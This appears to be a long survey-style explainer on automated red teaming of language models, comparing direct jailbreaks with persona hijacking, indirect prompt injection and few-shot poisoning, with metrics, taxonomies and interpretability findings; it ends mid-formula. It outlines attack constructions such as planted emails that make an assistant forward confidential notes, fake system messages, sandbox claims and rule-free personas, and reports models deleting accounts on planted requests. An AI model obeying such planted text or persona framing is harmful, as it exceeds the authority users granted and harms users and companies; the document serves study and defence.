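# Persona attacks, indirect prompt injection and few-shot poisoning in automated red teaming of language models, compared with direct jailbreaks

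## What a model reads, and what counts as an attack

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find out how it fails. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it means looking for inputs that lead a model to do something its developers tried to prevent. People can look for these inputs by hand, but there are practically endless possible inputs, and a model may answer the same one differently from one run to the next. Testers now often use a second model to search for them, which is called automated red teaming.

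The most familiar attack is the jailbreak, in which a user tries to get a model to produce something it learned to refuse in safety training. Automated systems also use persona hijacking, which replaces the model's role with one that has different rules. Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in content the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Few-shot poisoning controls the worked examples in the model's input so that the model continues their pattern, without changing its weights (the numbers fixed in training). All of these attacks depend on the input the model has when it answers.

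### The context

That material is the model's context. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection attacks, split it into three parts:

$$C = (s, u, d)$$

- $s$ is the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built or runs the application. A furniture shop's might tell the model to answer questions about orders and nothing else.
- $u$ is the user's message.
- $d$ is data: retrieved documents, web pages, the results of tools, stored memories, messages from other AI agents.

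Developers intend the model to follow $s$ and $u$ and to treat $d$ only as material. If an email in $d$ contains an order, the model should summarise the order without obeying it. The notation omits the model's own earlier replies, which are also in the context. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, developers may also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

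Retrieval-augmented generation is one of two mechanisms that fill $d$. A model's training stops at some date and leaves out most private files, so the application searches a document collection or the web for passages that match the user's question. It copies the best matches into the context beside the question, and the model answers from them. Quite possibly nobody at the company has read these passages. Anyone who can publish a page or send a document that the search will pick up can put text into $d$.

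The other is the tool call. A tool is a program that the application can run for the model, such as a web search, a weather lookup or an email client. In the sequence OpenAI describes, a system or developer message lists the available tools and how to address them. The model writes a message addressed to one of them. The application then runs the program, appends the output to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. A model that works through many such rounds with little supervision is usually called an agent. Every round adds more text to $d$. Some calls, like sending an email or deleting a file, are hard to undo, so an attack on an agent can have lasting effects outside the conversation, while an attack on a plain chatbot produces only text.

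### One sequence of tokens

The model reads a single sequence, although the notation suggests three separate inputs. Software converts every message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them together. Markers called role tags show where each message begins and whether it came from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The application sets these tags, so an outsider who writes a web page cannot relabel it as a user message. But the tags are just more input, and nothing forces the model to act on them beyond what it has learned, to some degree, to do.

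In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it read identical web text under different role tags. Because the text never varied, the classifiers could only learn the effect of the tags. The team then applied them to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that marked them as user text, so the scores depended on style and hardly at all on the tags. One conversation is thin evidence, but the same measure also tracked attack success in a larger test. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to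 70% where they found the most.

### Who outranks whom

Developers want the model to rank instructions by where they come from. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's document names six levels of authority. The last column maps them onto the three-part context.

| Level | What carries it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules that no message can override | Outside $C$, in the developer's rules |
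| System | OpenAI's own rules and system messages | $s$ |
| Developer | Instructions from the company building the application | $s$ |
| User | Instructions from the person using it | $u$ |
| Guideline | Defaults, such as tone, that context alone can change | Outside $C$, in the developer's rules |
| No authority | Tool results, earlier assistant messages, quoted or untrusted text | $d$, and quotations inside $s$ or $u$ |

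When two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence, or the later one if both come from the same level. Text at the lowest level counts only as information unless someone at a higher level gives it authority. For example, installation steps in a file have some authority if the user asks the agent to follow them, but none if the agent just happened to open the file. A single message can also contain both $u$ and $d$, as when a user pastes in a letter and asks for a reply to it.

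This is one company's ranking. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a similar one from several vendors' documents and caution that it is not a standard. Vendors disagree, for example, about how much weight a model's earlier replies should carry. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also record a later update to the OpenAI document, on 18 August 2026, though the listed changes do not mention the order of authority. Any such ranking describes a goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

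### Three definitions

In a direct jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to print the full lyrics of copyrighted songs. A user who is refused and then asks again, claiming to be a music teacher who has lost her handout, is attempting a jailbreak. The application's instructions may not mention lyrics, or there may be no application at all. The attack targets the rules set by training, which rank above all other instructions.

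Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of the application or the user. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and the text arrives in $u$. For example, a translation service's system prompt tells the model to translate whatever the user types into French. The user types an instruction to skip the translation and print a joke, and the model follows it instead of the application's instruction. The attack doesn't have to overcome safety training, because the model would tell a joke to anyone who asked.

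In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in $d$ and is someone other than the user. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to summarise a hotel's web page, and the hotel has added a line, in white letters on a white background, telling AI systems to call the breakfast the best in town. If the summary praises the breakfast because of that line, the injection has worked, and the traveller may never find out.

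The translation example is close to the original one. In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside posted several like it about GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", though a Twitter user had used the same phrase that May. He was drawing on SQL injection, an old weakness of database software. A program builds a database command by inserting the user's input into a prepared string, and a malicious user types something that the database runs as a command. Programmers fixed this by passing the command and the input separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

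Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested the attack systematically for the first time that November. They split it into goal hijacking, where the attacker makes the model print a chosen phrase, and prompt leaking, where the attacker extracts the application's hidden instructions. Across 35 application prompts, hand-written attacks on GPT-3 had a success rate of 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. The hijacking rate rose to 70% when the phrase was harmless. The strongest GPT-3 version they tried was the easiest to hijack. The model is long out of date, and in every case the attacker was the person typing the input.

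Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and introduced indirect prompt injection. They argued that retrieval makes data harder to distinguish from instructions, so an attacker can reach other people's systems without direct access to them. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

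Damianakis and Psounis write both forms of injection as a single operation. The attacker inserts a text $x$ into $u$ (direct) or into one of the segments of $d$ (indirect). The model produces a response $R$. A judge decides whether $R$ meets the attacker's objective $O$, and the attacker wants the $x$ that makes a yes most likely:

$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}]$$

The probability is there because the same $x$ can fail on one run and work on the next. The pair also separate the text's construction (how it is built) from its delivery (how it arrives). Direct and indirect attacks differ in their delivery.

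Jailbreaks and injections overlap because, on this account, a jailbreak is defined by its target, safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding a trusted instruction. Text that overrides a system prompt to extract content the model would otherwise refuse to produce is both. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection. A trick sent to a model with no system prompt can only be a jailbreak, because there is no trusted instruction to override. Others use the terms more loosely. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore cover jailbreaks, injections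 or both.

### The red-teaming loop

Trying every possible text to find good attacks is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ sequences of 50 tokens, by Damianakis and Psounis's count. An automated red-teaming system instead makes guesses and learns from them, using three components: the target model under test, an attacker model that writes the attacks, and a judge that decides whether each attack succeeded.

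The security firm behind NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* built a small chatbot that shows the parts at work. The bot had three tools: a weather lookup, a document fetcher and an email sender. Ordinary users could use only the weather lookup. No code enforced this. The application put a note about the user's permissions in front of each message and left the rest to the model. One objective, then, is to have the bot fetch a document for a user who has no right to it, which by the definitions above is a direct prompt injection. A full loop runs like this:

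1. The attacker model receives the objective and a description of the application, and writes a message.
2. The target model responds, in words or with a tool call.
3. The judge checks the response against the objective and returns a verdict or a score.
4. If the attack failed, the attacker model reads the response and the verdict and writes a revised message.

The loop ends when an attempt succeeds or when the attempt budget (the number of tries allowed per test case) runs out. More elaborate attacker models also use a strategy library, a stored set of approaches with notes on where each has worked.

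The judge can be another language model, as in NVISO's set-up, or a simple program if a successful attack leaves evidence the program can check. Ye and colleagues counted an attack on their file-leaking task as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Model judges make mistakes, as NVISO's first run showed. The judge passed 93.33% of test cases, but a manual check found one successful attack it had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Since one case changed the figure by 6.67 points, the suite had fifteen cases, and the judge had caught one of two successful attacks.

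### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. It has two common forms, and they can differ enormously:

$$\text{ASR per attempt} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}} \qquad \text{ASR per test case} = \frac{\text{cases with at least one success}}{\text{all cases}}$$

In a hypothetical run of 100 test cases, the attacker model gets up to 20 attempts at each case. It breaks 60 cases in an average of 8 attempts each and fails on the other 40 after using all 20. That makes 60 successes in 480 + 800 = 1,280 attempts, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 4.7% per attempt and 60% per test case.

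If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, at least one of $k$ attempts on a test case would succeed with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$, which is 64% for $p$ = 5% and $k$ = 20. In real test suites, the chance of success usually varies between cases. Suppose every attempt succeeds on 5 cases in 100 and no attempt succeeds on the other 95. The success rate per attempt is still 5%, but the rate per test case is also 5%, whether the budget is 1, 20 or 2,000 attempts. Converting between the two rates therefore requires knowing how the successes were spread across cases, and a rate per test case means little without its attempt budget.

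Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective. This is a rate per attempt, including every contestant's failed experiments, so it does not show how many of the challenges someone eventually solved.

After manual correction, attacks succeeded in about 13% of test cases in NVISO's plain run and about 27% in a second run, which used a strategy that keeps revising its attacks. The difference is only two cases out of fifteen, and NVISO warns that adding a strategy will not always help.

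## How the three kinds of attack differ from a direct jailbreak

"Persona" and "few-shot" describe how an attacker builds the text, "indirect" describes how the text reaches the model, and "jailbreak" describes what the attacker wants. One attack can therefore fit several of these terms. For example, an attacker could use a web page to tell a browsing agent that it is now an assistant without rules, show it examples of that assistant at work, and request something the model learned to refuse in safety training. This is a persona attack, a few-shot attack, an indirect prompt injection and a jailbreak. It would be a direct jailbreak if the user had written the text. Success rates for "persona attacks" and "indirect attacks" may count some of the same attacks, so comparing them means little unless the tester held everything else fixed.

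### Six classes of construction

In their survey, Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy called PIAtlas to sort prompt injections only by how they are constructed. They record delivery separately and leave out the attacker's goal and the search method (whether a person, an optimiser or another model came up with the text).

They derive the classes by holding the attacker's request fixed and looking for everything else in the text that could change. In their description, a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction. It reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation, and chooses a form for its response. They offer this as a simplified account of behaviour, not of what happens inside the network. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part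 gives one class. In their running example, an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address.

| Class | Part of the text that changes | What it exploits | The forwarding request, in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Trained instruction following | The order claims to cancel earlier ones |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Trust in the chat format | The order imitates a system message |
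| Obfuscation | Legibility | Filters and safety training that mostly cover plain text | The order is in code or another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Susceptibility to persuasion, learned from human writing | The writer claims to be an administrator |
| Scenario framing | The situation, meaning the world or role | Skill at role play | The text gives the model a new role |
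| Output coercion | The form of the response | The tendency to continue an answer once it has begun | The text dictates how the reply must open |

An instruction with none of these additions still counts as instruction manipulation, so nearly every injection belongs to that class. The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

The labels apply to stretches of text, and a whole attack can collect several. If a fake system message gives the model a new persona, the attack carries both structural spoofing and scenario framing. The rules for hard cases mostly depend on which part the words change:

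- A role given to the model is scenario framing, while a human claiming a role is social engineering. Telling the assistant that it is now a mail-forwarding agent changes its situation. Writing to it as the head of IT gives it a reason to obey.
- A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering. The same claim made through a fake role tag is structural spoofing.
- Faking something the assistant has already said is structural spoofing, and dictating what it says next is output coercion.
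- A false claim that the model is running in a harmless sandbox is scenario framing, whether the attacker presents it as pretence or as fact. A claim that the writer is conducting a security test is social engineering.
- Hiding text from human readers in a web page's code is delivery, because the model still receives ordinary text. Invisible characters that reach the model are obfuscation.

In this scheme, personas are one technique of scenario framing, beside simulations, fiction and games. Few-shot poisoning falls into three classes, so anyone using PIAtlas labels to count few-shot attacks would have to look in all three. Examples written as plain pairs of inputs and outputs count as instruction manipulation, because they stand in for a command. Examples written as earlier turns of the conversation count as structural spoofing, because they forge a record of what the user and the assistant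 said. A pattern with its last slot left open for the model to fill counts as output coercion.

### One request, three attacks

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant whose system prompt forbids sending internal documents to outside addresses. Someone wants the assistant to send the notes of a confidential meeting to an outside address.

In a persona attack, an employee tells the assistant to answer as a different agent that forwards mail and has no rule about outside addresses. The employee then asks this agent to send the notes.

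In an attack through a planted document, an outsider sends the employee an email containing an instruction to forward the notes. When the employee later asks the assistant to summarize her inbox, it reads the instruction along with her other emails.

The last version uses false examples. The application looks up similar past jobs in a store and shows them to the model as a guide. A contractor who can write to that store adds several fake jobs in which the assistant sends a set of notes to the outside address. When an employee then asks for help with her own notes, the assistant follows the pattern and sends them to that address.

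In a direct jailbreak of the same assistant, an employee might coax it into writing a threat to a colleague, something its safety training taught it to refuse.

| | Direct jailbreak | Persona | Planted document | False examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | An outsider | Someone who can write to the store of examples |
| Who is harmed | The colleague | The company | The user and the company | The user and the company |
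| Which rule is broken | A rule from safety training | The company's rule on outside addresses | The rule that retrieved text has no authority, and with it the company's rule | The same two rules |
| Does the request look harmful by itself? | Yes | No | No | There is no explicit request, only a pattern |
| How a tester judges success | A judge reads the text for a usable threat | A program checks whether the notes went out; adopting the role is not enough | A program checks whether the notes went out | A program checks whether the notes went out, ideally against runs without the false examples |

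The persona and false-example columns each describe only one way of delivering the attack. If the outsider puts the persona in his email, the answers on who attacks, who is harmed and which rule is broken become the same as for the planted document, although the attack is constructed in the same way as before. An employee could also type the false examples into the chat herself. The jailbreak column depends less on delivery, because the attacker in a direct jailbreak is by definition the user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also describes the user as the typical jailbreaker.

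The row on broken rules combines two checks that *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates. Source authorization concerns whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, and task alignment concerns whether the objective is allowed. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections pass the source check, because an authenticated user typed them, but fail the task check. Indirect injections fail the source check. A defence that only verifies where an instruction came from would therefore catch the planted email but not the employee's persona.

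Persona attacks differ from direct jailbreaks in whether anyone could properly make the request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a request for something the agent may never do in any context, such as help with a biological weapon. In a direct injection, the attacker asks for something that would be fine in another context but conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. The paper's example is an agent that reveals pricing algorithms, which might be acceptable in an internal audit. An agent that resists every jailbreak may therefore still give in to a direct injection. The paper's definition of a jailbreak is a little too strict for some cases, though. A model trained to refuse full song lyrics could properly print them for the songwriter, but tricking it into printing them for someone else would normally count as a jailbreak.

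### Why refusal training can miss an ordinary action

Safety training teaches a model to recognise and decline harmful requests, but a request to send meeting notes is harmless. Employees send them every day, and an assistant that always refused to do so would be of little use to them.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, turn this into a general argument. When a model writes a threat, the harm is in the text. If $\text{out}(a)$ is the text that a response $a$ produces, content harm is a function of that text alone, $h_c(\text{out}(a))$. A developer can label many outputs as harmful or harmless, train on them, and prevent the harm by withholding the output. For an action, harm depends on the authority it uses, $\text{auth}(a)$, and the authority the user granted, $A$. The action goes too far when

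$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

It also matters whether the order came from the user or from text that someone else planted.

Suppose the assistant sends the same notes to the same address in two runs, once because an authorised employee asked it to and once because an email contained the instruction. The outgoing command is identical, so a check based only on the command must either block the legitimate message or allow the attack.

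Li and Zhao's main example is more worrying because it involves training aimed at injections. According to an earlier study cited in their position paper, a model trained to reject injected instructions scored above 90% on a standard benchmark. Researchers then gave it a tool for deleting user accounts and planted requests that presented a deletion as a routine product demonstration. The trained model complied in 78% of these attacks, while the original model refused. Li and Zhao think the training had taught the model to spot suspicious wording, which these requests didn't contain.

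The argument that output checks can't separate the two runs seems right. The stronger claim, that nothing the model reads contains the missing information, seems overstated. In the forwarding example, the system prompt states the rule on outside addresses and a role tag marks the email as retrieved data. The original model's refusal to delete the account also suggests that the text contained some useful information. The experiments by Ye and colleagues point to a weaker explanation, since the tags were there but barely affected how the model classified the text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes this as a confused deputy problem, a security term for a program with legitimate powers that an outsider tricks into misusing them. The model relies on learned habits to settle conflicts between instructions, and training on harmful content does little to improve those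 habits for harmless-looking orders. Whether other training could improve them remains open.

Testing has a similar blind spot, because many safety scores record only whether the model refused malicious inputs and complied with benign ones. Li and Zhao would instead score whether the agent did the user's task, stayed within the authority the user granted, and avoided control by injected text. An assistant that summarises the inbox perfectly but also forwards the notes passes the first test and fails the other two, though the user sees only a good summary.

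### Attacks that are both, and attacks that are only one

The forwarding attacks are injections but not jailbreaks, because safety training has nothing against sending meeting notes.

The "grandma" exploit combines a persona with an appeal for sympathy. When a user sends it to a model with no system prompt, it is a jailbreak but not an injection. An injection could use the same construction, so a persona alone doesn't show which kind of attack it is.

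Attacks that are both jailbreaks and injections are easy to construct. TaskTracker, a dataset for detecting injections, includes harmful requests planted in retrieved data. By contrast, 20 of the 24 attack templates in the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark are jailbreaks aimed at safety training, so its scores mostly measure jailbreaking. Damianakis and Psounis's definition of injection excludes these templates.

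*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context, and a jailbreak then frees the model from its constraints. A planted document can carry both, with the jailbreak taking effect when the model retrieves it. This account is useful for attacks that require forbidden behaviour, but the paper also calls a successful jailbreak the key to the later steps. The forwarding example needs no jailbreak, because the assistant already has permission to send mail and the attacker only has to influence where the mail goes.

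Real incidents also mix construction and delivery. Damianakis and Psounis broke down 13 incidents that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. In one from October 2024, the security firm HiddenLayer hid an encoded command in a PDF and told Anthropic's computer-using agent that it was in a security-testing sandbox. In another, from April 2026, text in a code repository told coding agents that they were in a safe environment. Both are indirect injections with scenario framing, although they changed the agent's apparent surroundings rather than giving it a new persona. None of the 13 needed more than three classes, and only these two used scenario framing. In many, the clever part was the delivery, such as hiding a plain order where human reviewers wouldn't see it.

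### What 8,663 templates contain

To see which constructions testers use, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled 8,663 templates from it. A template is an attack text with a placeholder for the specific request. Of the labelled templates, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could revise their attempts.

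The median benchmark template combined two classes and three techniques. About 77% of templates used one or two classes, and none used more than five. The table shows the percentage of templates that contain each class, and lists AgentDojo, a common test of defences for agents, separately.

| Class | All 13 benchmarks (4,663) | AgentDojo (36) | LLMail-Inject (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 100% | 99% |
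| Structural spoofing | 35% | 94% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 8% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 89% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 0% | 12% |

Contestants disguised their text far more than benchmark authors did, and they forged its source about twice as often. Both tactics make sense against filters that inspect incoming text. A defence that stops a benchmark's plain orders may never have been tested against attacks that people write after watching a few attempts fail.

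Scenario framing showed the opposite pattern. The contestants may have had less need for a character without safety rules because they wanted an email sent, which the assistant could already do. This explanation would fit the difference between injections and jailbreaks, but the labels alone can't confirm it, and the pattern may be an accident of one contest.

Four common benchmarks for agent defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) each cover between two and four classes, and none contains a scenario-framed template. A good score on them is therefore no evidence that an agent would resist a persona planted in a document. AgentDojo's best-known attack poses as the user, which counts as social engineering rather than role play under the boundary rules. BrowseSafe, a benchmark for browser agents, uses scenario framing in 51% of its templates. The only two sources whose injections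 cover all six classes are small. CyberSecEval has 154 templates, and the set from Greshake and colleagues has 20.

### How far to trust the labels

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the templates and quoted the words that supported each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the templates himself without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched well, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques on a measure that penalises missing and surplus labels and gives 1 for a perfect match. But they agreed on the complete set of techniques for only 56% of templates. The share of scenario framing, which is a class, is therefore more reliable than the count of personas, which are a technique.

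Correcting for the differences lowers the measured share of obfuscation in LLMail-Inject from 69% to 63% and that of social engineering from 67% to 59%. The contrasts with the benchmarks remain. The check still depends on one person, who also helped design the categories, and nobody has repeated the labelling with a model from another company. The contest sample also over-represents successful attempts, because it covers about half of the submissions from the contest's first phase but includes every one marked as having triggered the email tool.

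The choice of six classes is also a judgement. Damianakis and Psounis call the number a heuristic and say that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged, which would remove the distinction between a human who claims a role and a model that is given one. In support of six, they checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. But they did the sorting themselves, and 709 of those categories described something other than construction.

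They also tested whether software could find similar groups without seeing the labels. Within a benchmark, the software put two templates with the same set of techniques in the same group 98% of the time, against 39% for templates with different sets. Across benchmarks, it grouped templates with the same techniques together only 0.3% of the time, against 15% for random pairs. The software evidently grouped templates by each benchmark's writing style as well as its constructions. A red-team agent that sorted attacks by this similarity could easily mistake a change of wording for a new strategy.

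## Giving the target model a different role

The email assistant in the forwarding example was already playing a role before the employee attacked it. A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, including the speech of many different characters. Developers then use further training, known as post-training, to teach it one character in particular, a helpful assistant that declines harmful requests. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, conclude that post-training ties models to this character only loosely. Persona hijacking takes advantage of the loose tie:

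1. The target model starts in its trained role and refuses most harmful requests. The three open-weight models that Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of harmful questions when no persona came first.
2. The attacker's text describes a substitute role, including what the character wants and which rules it follows.
3. The attacker makes the request. The model now produces what the character would say, so the character's rules decide whether it complies.
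4. The model stays in the role or returns to its default.

Some models never fully leave their default assistant role. When Lu and colleagues told Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named the lab that built it. A model can also return to the assistant role between two requests. In one test conversation, Qwen played an information broker who facilitates insider trading and answered several unethical requests in character. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's internal activity drifted back to the range typical of the assistant. It refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the reruns. Questions about the broker's background, by contrast, had pushed it deeper into the role.

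That is one conversation, but ordinary multi-turn chats showed a similar pattern. The user's latest message largely predicted how assistant-like the next answer would be ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but barely predicted the change from the previous answer ($R^2$ of 0.10). A role may therefore fade unless the conversation sustains it.

Leaving the assistant role doesn't in itself make a model harmful. When Qwen played an angel or a demon, its internal activity was about equally far from that of its assistant role, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

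### Personas, simulations, fiction and special modes

Personas are easy to confuse with the other kinds of scenario framing, because a single attack text often uses several.

| Frame | What it changes | What the email assistant reads, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Who is answering | It is now a different agent with no rule on outside addresses |
| Simulated environment | Where the model is acting | The mailbox is a test copy and nothing really leaves it |
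| Fiction | Whose words these are | It should write a story in which an assistant forwards the notes |
| Special mode | Which rules apply to the same assistant | A maintenance mode has suspended the rule |

Fiction works better for getting a model to produce content than to take actions, because a story can include the full lyrics of a song but can't send an email. A simulated environment suits attacks on agents, because it makes real actions seem to have no consequences. A special mode doesn't change the assistant's identity, so a defence that looks for a change of character may miss it.

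Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that personas and fiction also differ in the model's internal activity. They studied Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, while it answered as itself, answered as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features that people can often interpret. The personas kept many of the assistant's features. For example, a feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona. Story characters almost entirely lacked such features.

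With both personas and stories, the model entered a state the team calls immersive simulation mode, in which it speaks as a character instead of describing how it would play one. One feature of this mode was active in 7.7% of default samples, over 90% of samples for each persona, and every sample in which the user asked for a story. Suppressing the mode's features restored the assistant's usual manner. Amplifying any of three other features brought the assistant back even after a persona had begun to reply.

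The assistant role therefore seems to remain available while a model plays a persona, which would help explain why models slip back into it. The main findings also held on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. But all four personas were harmless and the prompts were everyday remarks, so it's unclear how much of the assistant remains when the character is designed to have no rules.

### Automated persona modulation in 2023

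Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, turned persona attacks into an automated procedure with four stages:

1. Choose a category of harm.
2. Write a request in that category that the model would normally decline.
3. Choose a character who would probably comply.
4. Write the prompt that gets the model to adopt the character.

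They estimated that a successful attack took one to four hours by hand. To save this work, they wrote a single prompt that made GPT-4 act as a research assistant, which carried out the last three stages. Producing 45 responses in one category took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3.

The test covered 43 categories. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a request, five characters and three prompts per character, and each target model answered every prompt three times. GPT-4 judged the resulting 1,935 responses per model. The rates below are per response.

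| Target model | Harmful without a persona | Harmful with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

A manual check found that the judge missed about a third of the harmful responses, so the true rates were probably higher. The paper's headline figure, a 185-fold increase for GPT-4, is less reliable because the 0.23% rate without personas represents only two harmful responses out of 860 (20 per category).

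It is also unclear how much of the increase came from overcoming refusals. One request asked how someone might spread their perspective widely, which a model can answer harmlessly but answers harmfully when playing an "aggressive propagandist". The highest rates across the three models were for promoting xenophobia (96%), disinformation (83%) and sexism (81%), where the opinions a character expresses can themselves be harmful.

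Where the persona is placed also matters. Shah and colleagues put it in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna, which the user of a finished application can't normally write. Claude 2 had no system prompt, so they put the persona in the user's message, and Claude 2 still had the highest rate of the three models.

Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 pairs of personas and questions from the same dataset on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and between 65.3% and 88.5% of responses were harmful. These models are newer than GPT-4, but the judge and sample were different, so we can't tell whether they are weaker. The team needed access to the models' internals, so it didn't test any frontier models.

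There is less evidence on frontier models. *SHAPE* (2026) tested tutoring systems built on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Gemini 2.5 series, and found role play generally more effective than four other kinds of jailbreak. But experienced attackers don't depend on role play. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and role play was one of several techniques among the other nine.

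### Why a character can displace a refusal

One explanation for why role play works is that an instruction to stay in character makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse harmful requests. *SHAPE* classifies role play under this kind of conflict, a category that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. The explanation is plausible, but it applies to any forceful instruction, so it doesn't explain why a character should work better than a plain order to comply.

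A model may learn to write in the voice of a villain during pretraining, the first stage of training, because the large amounts of text it is trained on include many villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Among jailbreak prompts, those that tried to change the assistant's character activated it most. Turning the feature up made the model answer in the style of a comically evil character.

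In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched one million web documents for the origins of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Both studies mainly concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly elsewhere, so they support the pretraining account of persona prompts only indirectly.

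Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested prompts that matched a bad character's outlook without telling the model to play a role. On two ordinary models, the prompts succeeded on 0% or 1% of 100 malicious instructions. The team then trained the models on answers from an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, and success rates rose to between 45% and 81%. Activity along an internal "evil" direction was strong during successful attacks but not during failed direct requests.

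So a prompt can bring out a character that training has already strengthened. In persona hijacking, by contrast, the model's weights stay the same and the prompt alone has to produce the persona. Su and colleagues note that their internal evidence is only correlational.

### Measuring the assistant role and holding it in place

If the assistant is one character among many, it should be possible to measure how far a model has moved away from it. At each token, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in this space that corresponds to one trait, such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the average activity when the trait is present minus the average when it is absent.

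Lu and colleagues did the same for the assistant as a whole. They had each model answer 240 questions in its default role and in 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. The assistant axis is the average activity of the default role minus the average across the other roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The main differences between roles were nearly identical in Gemma 2 27B before and after post-training, which supports the view that pretraining creates the characters and post-training selects one.

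The team then pushed the models' activity toward the assistant end of the axis during persona attacks. The models gave substantially fewer harmful answers, mostly without refusing outright. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts instead of the vandalism it had recommended before.

A constant push also affects answers that need no correction. Activation capping, the team's other intervention, acts only when the activity falls below a floor:

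$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

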